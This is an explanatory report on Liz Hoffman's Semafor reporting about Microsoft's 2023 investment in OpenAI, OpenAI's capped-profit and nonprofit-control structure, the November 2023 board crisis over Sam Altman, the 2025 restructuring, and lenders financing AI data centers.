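# Liz Hoffman's reporting on the 2023 OpenAI board crisis and the financing of AI

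## Who is Liz Hoffman and what does she cover?

Liz Hoffman is an American business journalist who reports on mergers, banks and the investors behind large companies. She is the business and finance editor of Semafor, a news organisation that Ben Smith and Justin Smith launched in October 2022, and the author of *Crash Landing* (2023), a book about how big companies got through the Covid-19 pandemic. Her coverage of AI began in January 2023, when she and her Semafor colleague Reed Albergotti reported that Microsoft was in talks to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. By autumn 2026 she was writing about the lenders who finance AI data centers.

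Contracts partly determine who controls an AI company. They set which investors can vote and which only receive a percentage of the profits, and whether the board needs the owners' consent to dismiss the chief executive. Private companies seldom publish these terms. Fortune (2023) reported that when Microsoft confirmed an investment in OpenAI in January 2023, it did not state the amount. Outsiders who want to know how control is divided therefore depend a good deal on reporters with sources among bankers, lawyers and investors. By early 2023, Hoffman had been such a reporter for about a decade.

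### Career and book

Hoffman comes from central Pennsylvania and studied at Tufts University and Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism, according to *Liz Hoffman*, the author page from her publisher, Penguin Random House. She was a senior reporter at Law360, a legal news service, where she covered corporate deals, finance and governance (the rules on who runs a company and who can remove them). At the Wall Street Journal, she covered mergers, corporate law and banking, and finished as a senior reporter, according to *WSJ's Hoffman departs for global news startup* (Ahmed, 2022).

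She spent nine years at the Journal, where she made her name by breaking news of mergers. Axios, in *Semafor hires Liz Hoffman as business and finance editor* (2022), highlighted her scoops on Dell's acquisition of the data-storage company EMC and Morgan Stanley's purchase of the online broker E*Trade. Adweek also lists Burger King's combination with Tim Hortons and a hostile bid for Hershey, the chocolate company in her hometown. Such scoops require learning about a negotiation from people close to it before either company announces it. Her reporting on OpenAI in 2023 was similar work, but on a private company with an odd structure.

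Semafor hired Hoffman in June 2022, four months before its website launched. Axios called her Semafor's first star reporter hire and said she would both edit the business coverage and be its lead writer, based in New York. She now writes a twice-weekly business briefing with Rohan Goswami, which Semafor says more than 50,000 senior executives read. They also host a Semafor business podcast, *Compound Interest*. CNBC hired her as an on-air contributor around the time her book came out.

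Her post has not changed since. Semafor listed her as "Business & Finance editor" on *IMF chief warns AI boom is masking economic fragility from oil shocks* (Hoffman, 2026), her September 28 article on the world economy, and on *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026), her October 15 article on the lenders.

*Crash Landing*, Hoffman's 2023 book, is subtitled an "inside story" of how the largest companies survived an economy "on the brink". Penguin Random House published it, according to the Milken Institute's speaker listing for her. The book is about the economic toll of the pandemic, according to her Semafor staff biography, and not about AI. Hoffman tells the story from the perspective of many companies under financial strain. Adweek called the book "kaleidoscopic" and singled out the fear and the gambles that separated winners from losers.

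### How Semafor separates news from opinion

Semafor prints most of its articles in a fixed format, the "Semaform", which anyone quoting Hoffman needs to understand. In *What is a Semaform, anyway*, published at the launch, Gina Chua, then Semafor's executive editor, objected that too much news mixes facts with analysis and proposed dividing articles into parts with separate headings (Chua, 2022). The first part is "The News", or "The Scoop" when the news is exclusive. "The Reporter's View" holds the analysis, "Room for Disagreement" gives a counterargument, "The View From" adds another perspective, and "Notable" points to good work elsewhere. Smith (2022), Semafor's co-founder, said the purpose was to rebuild trust by making clear which statements are fact and which are the journalist's view.

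The headings in Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (January 2023) separate shared reporting from opinion. "The Scoop" contains the reporting that Hoffman and Albergotti did together. "Reed's view" is Albergotti's opinion alone, including his judgments that the investment "isn't much of a gamble" and that working alongside OpenAI is "a huge coup for Microsoft". "Room for Disagreement" presents a case against the deal that neither reporter necessarily believed, which is that OpenAI would probably face fierce competition and nobody had shown how the new AI companies would keep rivals out.

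The article ends with an unusual section, "The View From ChatGPT", a short story that Semafor asked the chatbot to write in the voice of a Wall Street analyst. The fictional analyst looks back on the "incredible results" of a partnership whose new terms were still under negotiation when the article ran. A careless reader could attribute a prediction from the story to Semafor's business editor.

Within two days, Daring Fireball's *Semafor* (2023), a post on a widely read technology blog, introduced a quotation with "Liz Hoffman and Reed Albergotti, reporting for Semafor" and then reproduced several paragraphs of "Reed's view", including the phrase "huge coup". Readers had good reason to attribute that judgment to Hoffman, but the judgment there was Albergotti's. Adweek made a different error when it listed "Microsoft's investment in ChatGPT" among the stories she had broken. Microsoft was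 investing in OpenAI, and Albergotti had an equal share in the scoop.

The same risk came back in October 2026. A day after Hoffman's article on nervous lenders, Semafor published *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown* (Albergotti, 2026), a piece labeled "View" which argued that money would not be what finally derailed AI. A summary of "Semafor's position" on the AI boom that week would have merged two writers who were stressing different things. This report therefore attributes Albergotti's opinions only to Albergotti.

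*Meet the Smiths* (2022), a Columbia Journalism Review profile of Semafor's founders, noted at least three parodies of the format on launch day and said they showed how oversimplified it was. The magazine's review of the launch described the opening part of a Semafor article as the place for "undisputed facts". Yet "The Scoop" of January 2023 consisted of terms that Microsoft and OpenAI both declined to discuss and that the reporters warned might change. The heading usefully separates reporting from opinion, but how certain the reporting is depends on the sources.

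### What "people familiar with the matter" can establish

Hoffman and Albergotti attributed the terms of the Microsoft deal to "people familiar with the matter", a stock phrase in business journalism for sources whose names the reporter knows but doesn't publish. A person who discussed the same deal later that month asked for anonymity "because the information isn't public", according to Fortune. People who negotiate deals often work under confidentiality agreements and could lose their jobs or be sued if they were named.

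The plural in the phrase means the reporters had at least two sources, and they judged those sources to be in a position to know. Semafor also staked its reputation on them, which matters more when the reporter has a long record that can be checked against later announcements. But the reader does not learn which side of the deal the sources were on, whether they had read the contract or only heard about it, or what they stood to gain from publication. A shareholder who hopes to sell might welcome a published report of a high valuation, the value of the whole company implied by the price investors pay for part of it. Nothing indicates that this happened in January 2023, but an outsider cannot rule it out from the phrase alone.

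Besides its unnamed sources, Semafor cited documents sent to prospective investors, which set out the deal's terms and a target of closing by the end of 2022. Such documents are good evidence of what was offered but weaker evidence of what anyone signed. Hoffman and Albergotti kept that distinction, writing that it was unclear whether the deal was final, that the terms and amount could change, and that the deal could fall through. Later retellings tend to drop these hedges, turning "was in talks to invest $10 billion" into "invested $10 billion".

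Other newsrooms soon reported the story too. Bass (2023), reporting for Bloomberg on January 10, wrote that Microsoft was discussing an investment of "as much as $10 billion", and also relied on people familiar with the plans. On the same day, Fortune (2023) cited its own sources, who said OpenAI meant to spend the money on computing, research and staff. The agreement between these reports ought to raise a reader's confidence, though by less than if the sources were named, because two newsrooms may have called the same banker.

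Microsoft then confirmed that it was making a new investment, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a statement about the partnership. The company did not confirm the amount, so Fortune still had to attribute the $10 billion, now "over multiple years", to a single unnamed source. Part of a scoop can become official while the rest remains unconfirmed, so each term of the deal needs checking separately.

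### Has she stated a view on AI risk?

Hoffman has made no known statement on AI risk (severe harm from advanced AI systems) or alignment (the effort to make such systems pursue the aims people intend). Her biographies at Semafor and Penguin Random House describe her as a reporter on deals and financial markets and mention no position on AI. AI comes up on her podcast as a business subject. According to Semafor's episode notes, in spring 2026 she and her co-hosts asked the head of the payments company Klarna about his experiment with AI customer service, and talked with the Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal about whether AI might be good for journalism.

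Author biographies and episode notes are short and written for other purposes, so the lack of any mention there is weak evidence that she has never spoken on the matter. Her choice of stories doesn't show her opinion either. A journalist who reports that lenders are anxious about AI is reporting their fear of losing money, and might privately think the technology dangerous, harmless or overrated.

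### Nonprofit control and capped profit at OpenAI in 2023

Two features of OpenAI's structure recur throughout Hoffman and her colleagues' reporting on the company. The first is nonprofit control, in which a charity's board, rather than investors, governed the business. *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023) draws on a late-2022 map of the corporate structure, which showed the nonprofit with full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees and minority investors, including Microsoft and several venture capital firms. The nonprofit's board had six seats, and according to Mathews no member could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. The venture investors had bought existing shares from employees and earlier backers through organised sales called tender offers. They received a profit share, a right to a percentage of the company's profits, but no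 board seat. (Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and an early backer of OpenAI, is a different person from Liz Hoffman.) Under this arrangement, the board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 without telling investors beforehand.

The second feature, capped profit, gave nobody a vote. An investor in OpenAI's business could earn only up to a fixed limit, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fund invests $10 million under a cap of ten times its investment. It can collect at most $100 million, so if its share of the profits would otherwise have been $150 million, the remaining $50 million goes to the nonprofit. Semafor reported in January 2023 that the cap differed among sets of investors, and that any cap was unusual in venture deals, where backers hope for 20 or 30 times their money. Under the terms then proposed,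 the nonprofit's stake would be 2% once Microsoft had recovered its investment. That 2% was the nonprofit's share of the profits before investors reached their caps, and it did not affect who could hire and fire.

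## What did she report about Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, and how did the deal change?

On January 9, 2023, Hoffman and Albergotti reported in Semafor that Microsoft had been in talks to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. Venture firms would also invest, and the deal would value OpenAI at $29 billion including the new money. Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment. After that, Microsoft would have 49%, other investors another 49% and OpenAI's nonprofit parent 2%, with a cap on what each set of investors could earn.

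The Information had already reported in October 2022 that Microsoft was discussing a larger stake, and the Wall Street Journal had reported the $29 billion valuation the week before Hoffman and Albergotti's story. Hoffman and Albergotti added the size of the investment and how the profits would be divided.

The reporters warned that the deal might not be final, and wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI's spending on Microsoft's cloud computing would count toward repaying Microsoft. For example, if OpenAI took the $10 billion and spent $6 billion of it renting Microsoft's computers, and that spending counted, Microsoft would be more than halfway repaid before OpenAI had made any profit. If it did not count, Microsoft would keep the $6 billion in sales and still be owed the full $10 billion. The reporters gave no figures for the caps and did not discuss who would choose OpenAI's directors.

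In "Reed's view", Albergotti thought Microsoft was not risking much, because most of the money would go back to it through this cloud spending. He also thought $29 billion was a big valuation for a company that had not worked out its business model.

### How the profits would have been divided

Suppose OpenAI earned a steady profit of $4 billion a year and Microsoft had only the new $10 billion to recover. Microsoft would take 75%, or $3 billion a year. It would recover its money in about three years and four months, when OpenAI's total profit reached $13.3 billion ($10 billion divided by 0.75). After that, Microsoft would take $1.96 billion a year, the other investors together would take the same, and the nonprofit would get $0.08 billion, until the caps applied.

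OpenAI was nowhere near such profits. Mathews and Kahn (2023) reported in *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* that it had revenue of only about $35 million in 2022. Deal documents seen by Fortune (2023) projected a loss of more than $508 million for that year.

Those documents, which Fortune described two days after the scoop, also complicate the example. Investors called "first close partners" would get their money back before Microsoft got its 75%, though Fortune could not identify them. Microsoft had already put in $3 billion, not the $1 billion publicly known, so it would have $13 billion to recover. At $4 billion of profit a year, that would take four years and four months, leaving aside the first close partners.

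Under the caps in the documents, Microsoft could make up to $92 billion, about seven times its investment, and the venture investors up to $150 billion. If the recovered $13 billion counted toward Microsoft's cap, the company in the example would need another 40 years to reach it. A company with profits of $40 billion a year would reach it in about four and a half years. The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, and OpenAI had adopted it with that outcome in mind. Mathews and Kahn explained the premise that a company that built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically useful work at least as well as people, would become the most valuable in the world. In that case the nonprofit would collect far more than 2%, because it would receive everything above the caps.

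### Why 49% gave Microsoft no power over the board

Microsoft's 49% stake was only a share of OpenAI's profits. The board that governed OpenAI's business belonged to a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, so Microsoft could not buy votes there. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and an investor with 49% of the votes usually comes close to deciding who runs the business.

The scoop's wording made it easy to miss that Microsoft's stake did not bring control of OpenAI. Hoffman and Albergotti wrote that the later split "reflects ownership of OpenAI" and called Microsoft's part a "49% stake", which a reader used to ordinary companies would take to include votes. Mathews and Kahn wrote more clearly the next morning that the nonprofit's board kept control of the company and its intellectual property, and their list of the board's members included no Microsoft executive. When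 the deal became official on January 23, OpenAI (2023) also described itself in its announcement as a capped-profit company "governed by the OpenAI non-profit".

### How well the scoop held up

The $10 billion figure held up best. Other newsrooms reported the same figure within a day, and Bass added that Microsoft would pay over several years. Official confirmation took much longer. The January 23 announcement by Microsoft (2023) left out the amount, the stake and the profit terms. It did disclose that Microsoft would be OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, which the scoop had not included.

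Some newsrooms handled the missing dollar figure more carefully than others. Semafor's *Microsoft announces new multi-billion dollar investment in ChatGPT creator OpenAI* (Capelouto, 2023) repeated only that Microsoft had been "in talks" over $10 billion. The headline of Fortune's *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (2023) said Microsoft was "officially" putting up the $10 billion.

Microsoft first disclosed a total in October 2024, in a quarterly filing whose footnote listed "total funding commitments of $13 billion," GeekWire reported. That equals the $10 billion Hoffman and Albergotti reported plus the $3 billion in Fortune's documents. Microsoft had paid $11.8 billion of that by the end of March 2026, according to a later quarterly filing.

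The scoop's account of the $29 billion valuation is more doubtful. Hoffman and Albergotti tied it to the round that included Microsoft's money, but Mathews and Kahn reported in Fortune that it belonged to the venture capitalists' separate tender offer. The arithmetic gives Fortune's version some support. A $10 billion investment in a company worth $29 billion afterwards would normally buy about 34% of it, not 49%. Microsoft's earlier investments could explain part of that gap, but it is still a reason to doubt that Microsoft invested at a $29 billion valuation.

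Fortune's documents also gave the 75% profit share, and added that the first close partners had an earlier claim on profits. The 49–49–2 division has less support, because Mathews and Kahn credited it to Semafor and did not say they had confirmed it. Three years later, evidence that Fortune's documents were genuine emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) described Microsoft planning documents from early 2023, disclosed in court, with a target return of $92 billion, exactly the cap Fortune had reported.

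### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI later decided that this structure made it too hard to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Investors would get ordinary shares. The nonprofit would also get shares and would run charitable programs, but it would no longer control the business.

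In April 2025, twelve former employees opposed the plan in a brief filed in Musk's lawsuit. They argued that nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used it to recruit staff. *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter signed the same month by former employees, law professors and others, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. The signatories' legal argument was about who could hold OpenAI to its purpose. A charity's directors owe a duty to its mission, and a state attorney general can sue to enforce it. The directors of a public benefit corporation may balance the mission against profit, and the people who can sue them over that balance are mainly shareholders. The signatories also objected to losing the caps, which reserved the largest gains for the public.

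OpenAI first answered that the plan would leave the nonprofit very rich. That did not address the objection about control, because a rich charity that owns a minority of the shares still can't stop the company from doing something dangerous. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI gave way and said the nonprofit would stay in charge. It kept the plan to replace capped profits with ordinary shares.

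Microsoft also had to agree to a restructuring. It could not vote on OpenAI's board, but its contracts gave it bargaining power, and The Daily Upside described it as a longtime obstacle. The companies announced a preliminary agreement in September 2025, which Fortune (2025) noted again left out the financial details.

OpenAI completed the conversion on October 28, 2025. Delaware's attorney general did not object, but set conditions. One was that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Nolan (2025) also reported that the Foundation had committed $25 billion to health research and to helping society cope with disruption from AI, and presented the commitment as an attempt to soften the objections.

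It is still debatable how much the Foundation's control matters in practice. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so in a dispute they would largely be supervising themselves. O'Brien (2026) wrote in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that OpenAI remains "technically" under a nonprofit's control.

### What Microsoft and the nonprofit hold now

Microsoft held about 27% of the new company after the conversion, a stake that OpenAI (2025) valued at roughly $135 billion. The percentage is on an "as-converted diluted basis", which counts all the shares that would exist if everyone with a right to shares received them. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake was 32.5%. According to the accounting newsletter Deep Quarry, this was the first time Microsoft had disclosed meaningful details about the value of its investment, almost three years after the scoop.

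Under the 2023 terms, Microsoft was due 49% of OpenAI's future profits, but only after it had recovered its money and only up to a cap. Its 27% stake is a share of the whole company, with no cap on its value, so the change from 49% to 27% does not mean that its stake shrank. On paper, the 27% was already worth more than the $92 billion that Microsoft could have earned in total under the earlier terms.

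The Daily Upside reported that the Foundation received 26% of the company. In exchange, it gave up its 2% and, more importantly, its right to everything above the caps. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose the only caps were the two that Fortune reported, $242 billion in all, and that the Foundation kept its full 26%. The new terms would then be better for the Foundation only if OpenAI's lifetime profits came to less than about $330 billion. Other investors had caps too, which would push that threshold higher. The new stake is valuable even if OpenAI has only ordinary success, while the old claim paid off only in extreme success, the case critics cared about most.

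Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, a term that did not appear in the January 2023 scoop. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, put the share at 20%. OpenAI has to pay it even while losing money. Under the October 2025 agreement, the payments would continue until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had built AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it, which helps explain why they wanted an independent panel.

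They dropped that condition six months later. Under an amendment of April 27, 2026, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, at the same percentage but subject to a total cap, according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud provider.

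The companies did not publish the cap. Business Today's *OpenAI-Microsoft cap AI revenue-sharing payouts at $38 billion* (2026) took its figure from The Information, which relied on one person familiar with the arrangement. If that figure and the 20% revenue share are both right, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of sales. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* repeated an estimate that the change could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. Those savings plus the $38 billion cap would equal 20% of about $675 billion in sales, so the estimate assumes extraordinary growth. Under the 2023 terms, money above an investor's cap went to the nonprofit, whereas money above the new cap stays with OpenAI and benefits Microsoft as a shareholder.

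Microsoft also earns a great deal from OpenAI as a customer. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*, and $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. These figures support Albergotti's point that the money would come back to Microsoft through its cloud business, though they don't subtract what Microsoft spends on the data centers. om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) is more suspicious of the arrangement, because OpenAI spends Microsoft's cash on Microsoft's computers and Microsoft reports the spending as AI revenue, but it found nothing improper.

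In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded a net gain of $6.5 billion from its OpenAI investments, after losses of $4.8 billion and $1.5 billion in the previous two years. Most of the gain was an accounting effect of the restructuring, not profits that OpenAI had paid out.

More of these terms may soon become public. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing. By then investors valued it at $852 billion, O'Brien reported, and a judge had dismissed Musk's challenge to the conversion after a jury found he had sued too late. If OpenAI goes ahead, it will have to publish a prospectus describing its major shareholders and important contracts.

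## What could investors do when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman?

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, and took him back five days later. Investors had no vote in either decision. According to The Verge Today (2026), four of the six directors had signed the dismissal the day before: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever told Altman he was fired on a video call while Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article about Karen Hao's book on OpenAI. Publicly, the board said only that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with it. Greg Brockman, who had lost his post as chairman, quit the same day.

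Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and quickly tried to bring Altman back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them. By Wednesday, November 22, Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, Semafor reported, and Altman accepted an independent investigation.

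Investors had no seat on the board, so they got no warning. One investor told Fortune anonymously that nobody had informed them, and Microsoft was just as surprised. Its CEO, Satya Nadella, said "Surprises are bad" and wanted changes to OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). Investors could not outvote the directors, so they could only make it harder for the directors to stand by their decision.

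### What Hoffman wrote and what her colleagues reported

Liz Hoffman has no known scoop on the crisis, and her known contribution between November 17 and 30 is a few lines of comment in her November 21 business newsletter, *A Hollywood mogul's Gulf deal* (Hoffman, 2023). In a joke list of things to buy and sell, she rated Altman a "buy" because he seemed to have "the upper hand, or at least public opinion on his side". She also wrote that OpenAI's investors now held "shares of uncertain value" and had been "forewarned", and turned to Albergotti for more.

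Albergotti did the main reporting. He wrote the November 18 scoop on Microsoft's payments and the November 19 story *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023), about Hoffman, who had left the board that March. He was also the Semafor guest on CNBC's podcast that week, according to Metacast's *OpenAI's Employee Revolt & Turkey Travel Tips* (2023). Semafor published *Sam Altman was raising a VC fund when OpenAI fired him* (2023) on the evening of the firing. The archived copy has no byline, so the story can only be credited to Semafor.

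### Microsoft's unpaid money

When the board fired Altman, OpenAI had received only "a fraction" of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, according to *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023). Microsoft was paying in instalments, and a significant part came as cloud credits, which are prepaid use of Microsoft's computers, rather than cash.

Both arrangements gave Microsoft leverage it would not have had if it had paid in full. With $10 billion in the bank, OpenAI could have fallen out with Microsoft and still paid its staff. Instead, it was spending heavily, was waiting for much of its money, and could use the credits only at Microsoft, its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft was better protected, because its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would let it keep running the current models on its own servers. But it still had a lot to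 lose, because it had built OpenAI's technology into Windows, Office and GitHub.

No evidence has emerged that Microsoft threatened to withhold a payment. Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to OpenAI, and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff the same in a memo that Albergotti published. Microsoft's right to stop paying would have depended on its contract, and Albergotti wrote that it was unclear whether the firing had breached that contract. His scoop is good evidence that Microsoft could have put financial pressure on OpenAI, but the directors may have felt that pressure without anyone mentioning it.

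### Microsoft's offer to hire the staff

Microsoft's offer of jobs put more visible pressure on the board. Employees who quit could now move together to a company that already had the computers and a license to the models, whereas they would probably have scattered among many companies otherwise. According to Semafor's news briefing, Albergotti reported that Nadella had "checkmated" the board, since Microsoft would do well whether it absorbed OpenAI's staff or Altman went back.

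Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was less firm than it sounded. The staff's letter to the board said Microsoft had "assured us there are positions for all OpenAI employees", but a Business Insider article, reposted by the blog plawiuk (2023), cited sources who said these assurances were only verbal.

Testimony in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft suggests that Microsoft was nonetheless serious. California Insider reported that Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new company by November 18, the day after the firing. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft.

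Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. He said he had wanted to stop the group from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. The American Bazaar reported that he told the court his remark about OpenAI during the crisis, "We are below them, above them, around them", was meant to reassure customers. Microsoft was a defendant, so he had a reason to play down its influence. Even if his denial is true, the offer would still have put pressure on the board, because it made the employees' threat to leave believable.

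### The threat of a lawsuit

Some venture investors considered suing the board, Beltran (2023) reported in Fortune on November 21. They feared that their stakes would become worthless if Altman went to Microsoft. A lawsuit was probably their weakest means of pressure, because to win, an investor would normally have to show that the directors had broken a duty owed to investors, and these directors' duty was to a charity's mission. Semafor noted that OpenAI's own terms put it "under no obligation" to make a profit.

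Even a weak lawsuit can frighten directors who would have to defend against it. Toner later said that a lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023), but that lawyer worked for OpenAI, not an investor. No investor is known to have sued before Altman returned.

The firing also raised the legal question of whether Altman had misled investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenaed OpenAI in December 2023 as part of an inquiry into this, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the newsletter securitiex.

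### The $86 billion tender offer

Before the firing, OpenAI was arranging a tender offer in which investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital would buy employees' units at a valuation of $86 billion. Employees of a private company can't sell their stakes on a stock exchange, so a tender offer may be their only chance for years to turn them into cash. This one was especially attractive because the valuation had been $29 billion at the start of the year. If no new units had been issued since, units worth $1 million then would sell for almost $3 million in the offer.

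Altman's firing put the sale in doubt. The buyers had not yet paid, and few investors would buy shares at an $86 billion valuation in a company about to lose its chief executive and much of its staff. Employees might have had to accept a lower price later, or might have found no buyer. Bringing Altman back was the most likely way to rescue the sale, so employees had a financial reason to want him back, whatever they thought of him as a manager. The sale went ahead in early 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion or more, according to a New York Times report that securitiex quoted.

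The outside directors had no units to sell, so the tender offer could influence them only through the staff. The offer also complicated the employees' threat to leave for Microsoft, because their OpenAI units would have lost most of their value if everyone had gone. The threat made financial sense only if the board was likely to give in or Microsoft was likely to compensate them. The $29 billion that Nadella later acknowledged would have been enough to pay 770 employees almost $38 million each, though nothing suggests he planned to divide it equally.

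None of this proves that employees signed for the money. Some may have been loyal to Altman, afraid for their jobs, or reluctant to be among the few who hadn't signed. Semafor reported that some employees began asking about jobs at rival AI companies even after it was clear that Altman would return, which is hard to explain by the tender offer alone.

### Why did the board give way?

The evidence is strongest for the staff's threat to leave as the immediate cause. More than nine in ten employees signed the letter. *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) noted that Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the firing. In June 2026, Murati said at a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to restore Altman, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (凤凰网科技, 2026). She has an interest in that account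 because it justifies her own conduct, but Nadella also testified that he had feared a mass exit.

Investors were campaigning at the same time. The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* carried a headline on November 20 about their hopes that Altman would return if the board resigned. Investors who had won control would normally take board seats, but *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* (Meyer, 2023) reported that the new board would have none for Microsoft, Khosla Ventures, Sequoia Capital or Thrive. Microsoft received only a non-voting observer's place, which it gave up in 2024. Investors seem to have mattered mostly through their effect on employees, who had another place to work and money to lose because of them.

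The board's members were also reluctant to say why they had fired Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's 2025 book. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them. In his memo, Lightcap told employees that the decision was not a response to "malfeasance" or to the company's safety practices, and blamed a "breakdown in communication". A week after Altman's return, a senior employee told Semafor that staff were "still in the dark about a lot of things".

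The directors did have reasons they could have given. Hagey's book describes Altman telling the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned it had approved only one. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Sutskever had given them a 52-page memo of complaints, much of it based on material from Murati, according to The Verge Today. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

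Murati's behavior is a reason to doubt that publishing these reasons would have saved the board. She had supplied much of the case against Altman, yet she worked to bring him back once she thought the company might collapse. While he was out, he texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad," as Fortune (2026) reported from the trial. Toner testified that Murati was watching which way the wind blew without realizing that she was the wind, which suggests Toner thought Murati's public support could have changed the outcome. Still, most employees knew far less than Murati did, so an explanation might have persuaded some of them not to sign.

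The trial did not settle which account is right, because Musk lost for having sued too late.

### Can a safety-minded board overrule its investors?

The pessimistic reading is that legal control of an AI company gives a board little power when the company depends on other people's money and computers. OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Altman but gave in within a week. CJR noted that, according to the staff's letter, the directors had said destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. A board that believes this should be hard to threaten with the company's collapse. But under Microsoft's offer, the same researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft after a collapse, using OpenAI's technology, with no nonprofit above them. Directors worried about safety could reasonably have decided that giving in left them with more influence than holding out.

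The counterargument is that this board failed through its own conduct. "Bad governance can destroy a company," the law professor Evan Epstein told Fortune (2023) during the crisis. The board had shrunk from nine members to six, and its members had feuded for over a year, partly about whom to appoint to the empty seats, according to a New York Times report summarized by Willison (2023). Albergotti argued in "Reed's view" on November 19 that an inexperienced board can be worse for a startup than one with an apparent conflict of interest, and that Reid Hoffman might have had the stature to stop the firing. Sutskever himself called the board "rushed" and "inexperienced" in a deposition, according to *Disappearing Emails*, a post on ppb1701's personal blog. He had been weighing his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat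 With Musk* (2026), so there was time to prepare a successor whom the staff would accept.

It's also disputed whether this was a fight about safety. Albergotti told Marketplace's *Why OpenAI's board fired CEO Sam Altman* (2023) that the departures came largely from a conflict between OpenAI's profit goals and the board's safety mission. A week after Altman's return, a person familiar with the negotiations told Semafor that the board had not fired him over the risks of OpenAI's technology or the pace of its progress. The later testimony falls between these two accounts. The directors complained that they couldn't trust what Altman told them, and some of the statements they doubted concerned safety reviews. The episode is therefore an imperfect test of whether a board could stop a dangerous project, because these directors never told employees that they were trying to stop one.

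The board's mistakes explain why it lost so quickly and with so few allies, but they don't show that a competent board would have won. Better directors might have kept Murati and much of the staff on their side, but Microsoft would still have owed OpenAI most of its promised investment, supplied its computers and been able to hire anyone who left.

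## How does she explain the financing of the AI boom?

In 2023 OpenAI relied on one company, Microsoft, for its computers and most of its money. By 2026 the leading AI companies wanted to build more than any single partner could pay for, and Hoffman was writing about the lenders who supplied the rest. The title of her October 15, 2026 article states her main claim, that the boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips. Hoffman reported that "fear and exasperation" among these lenders were "sharpening noticeably".

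Lenders know whether they are willing to lend, so their mood is evidence. But they gain from sounding worried, because a borrower who thinks money is scarce will accept a higher interest rate. How much they lend, and at what rates, is better evidence than what they say.

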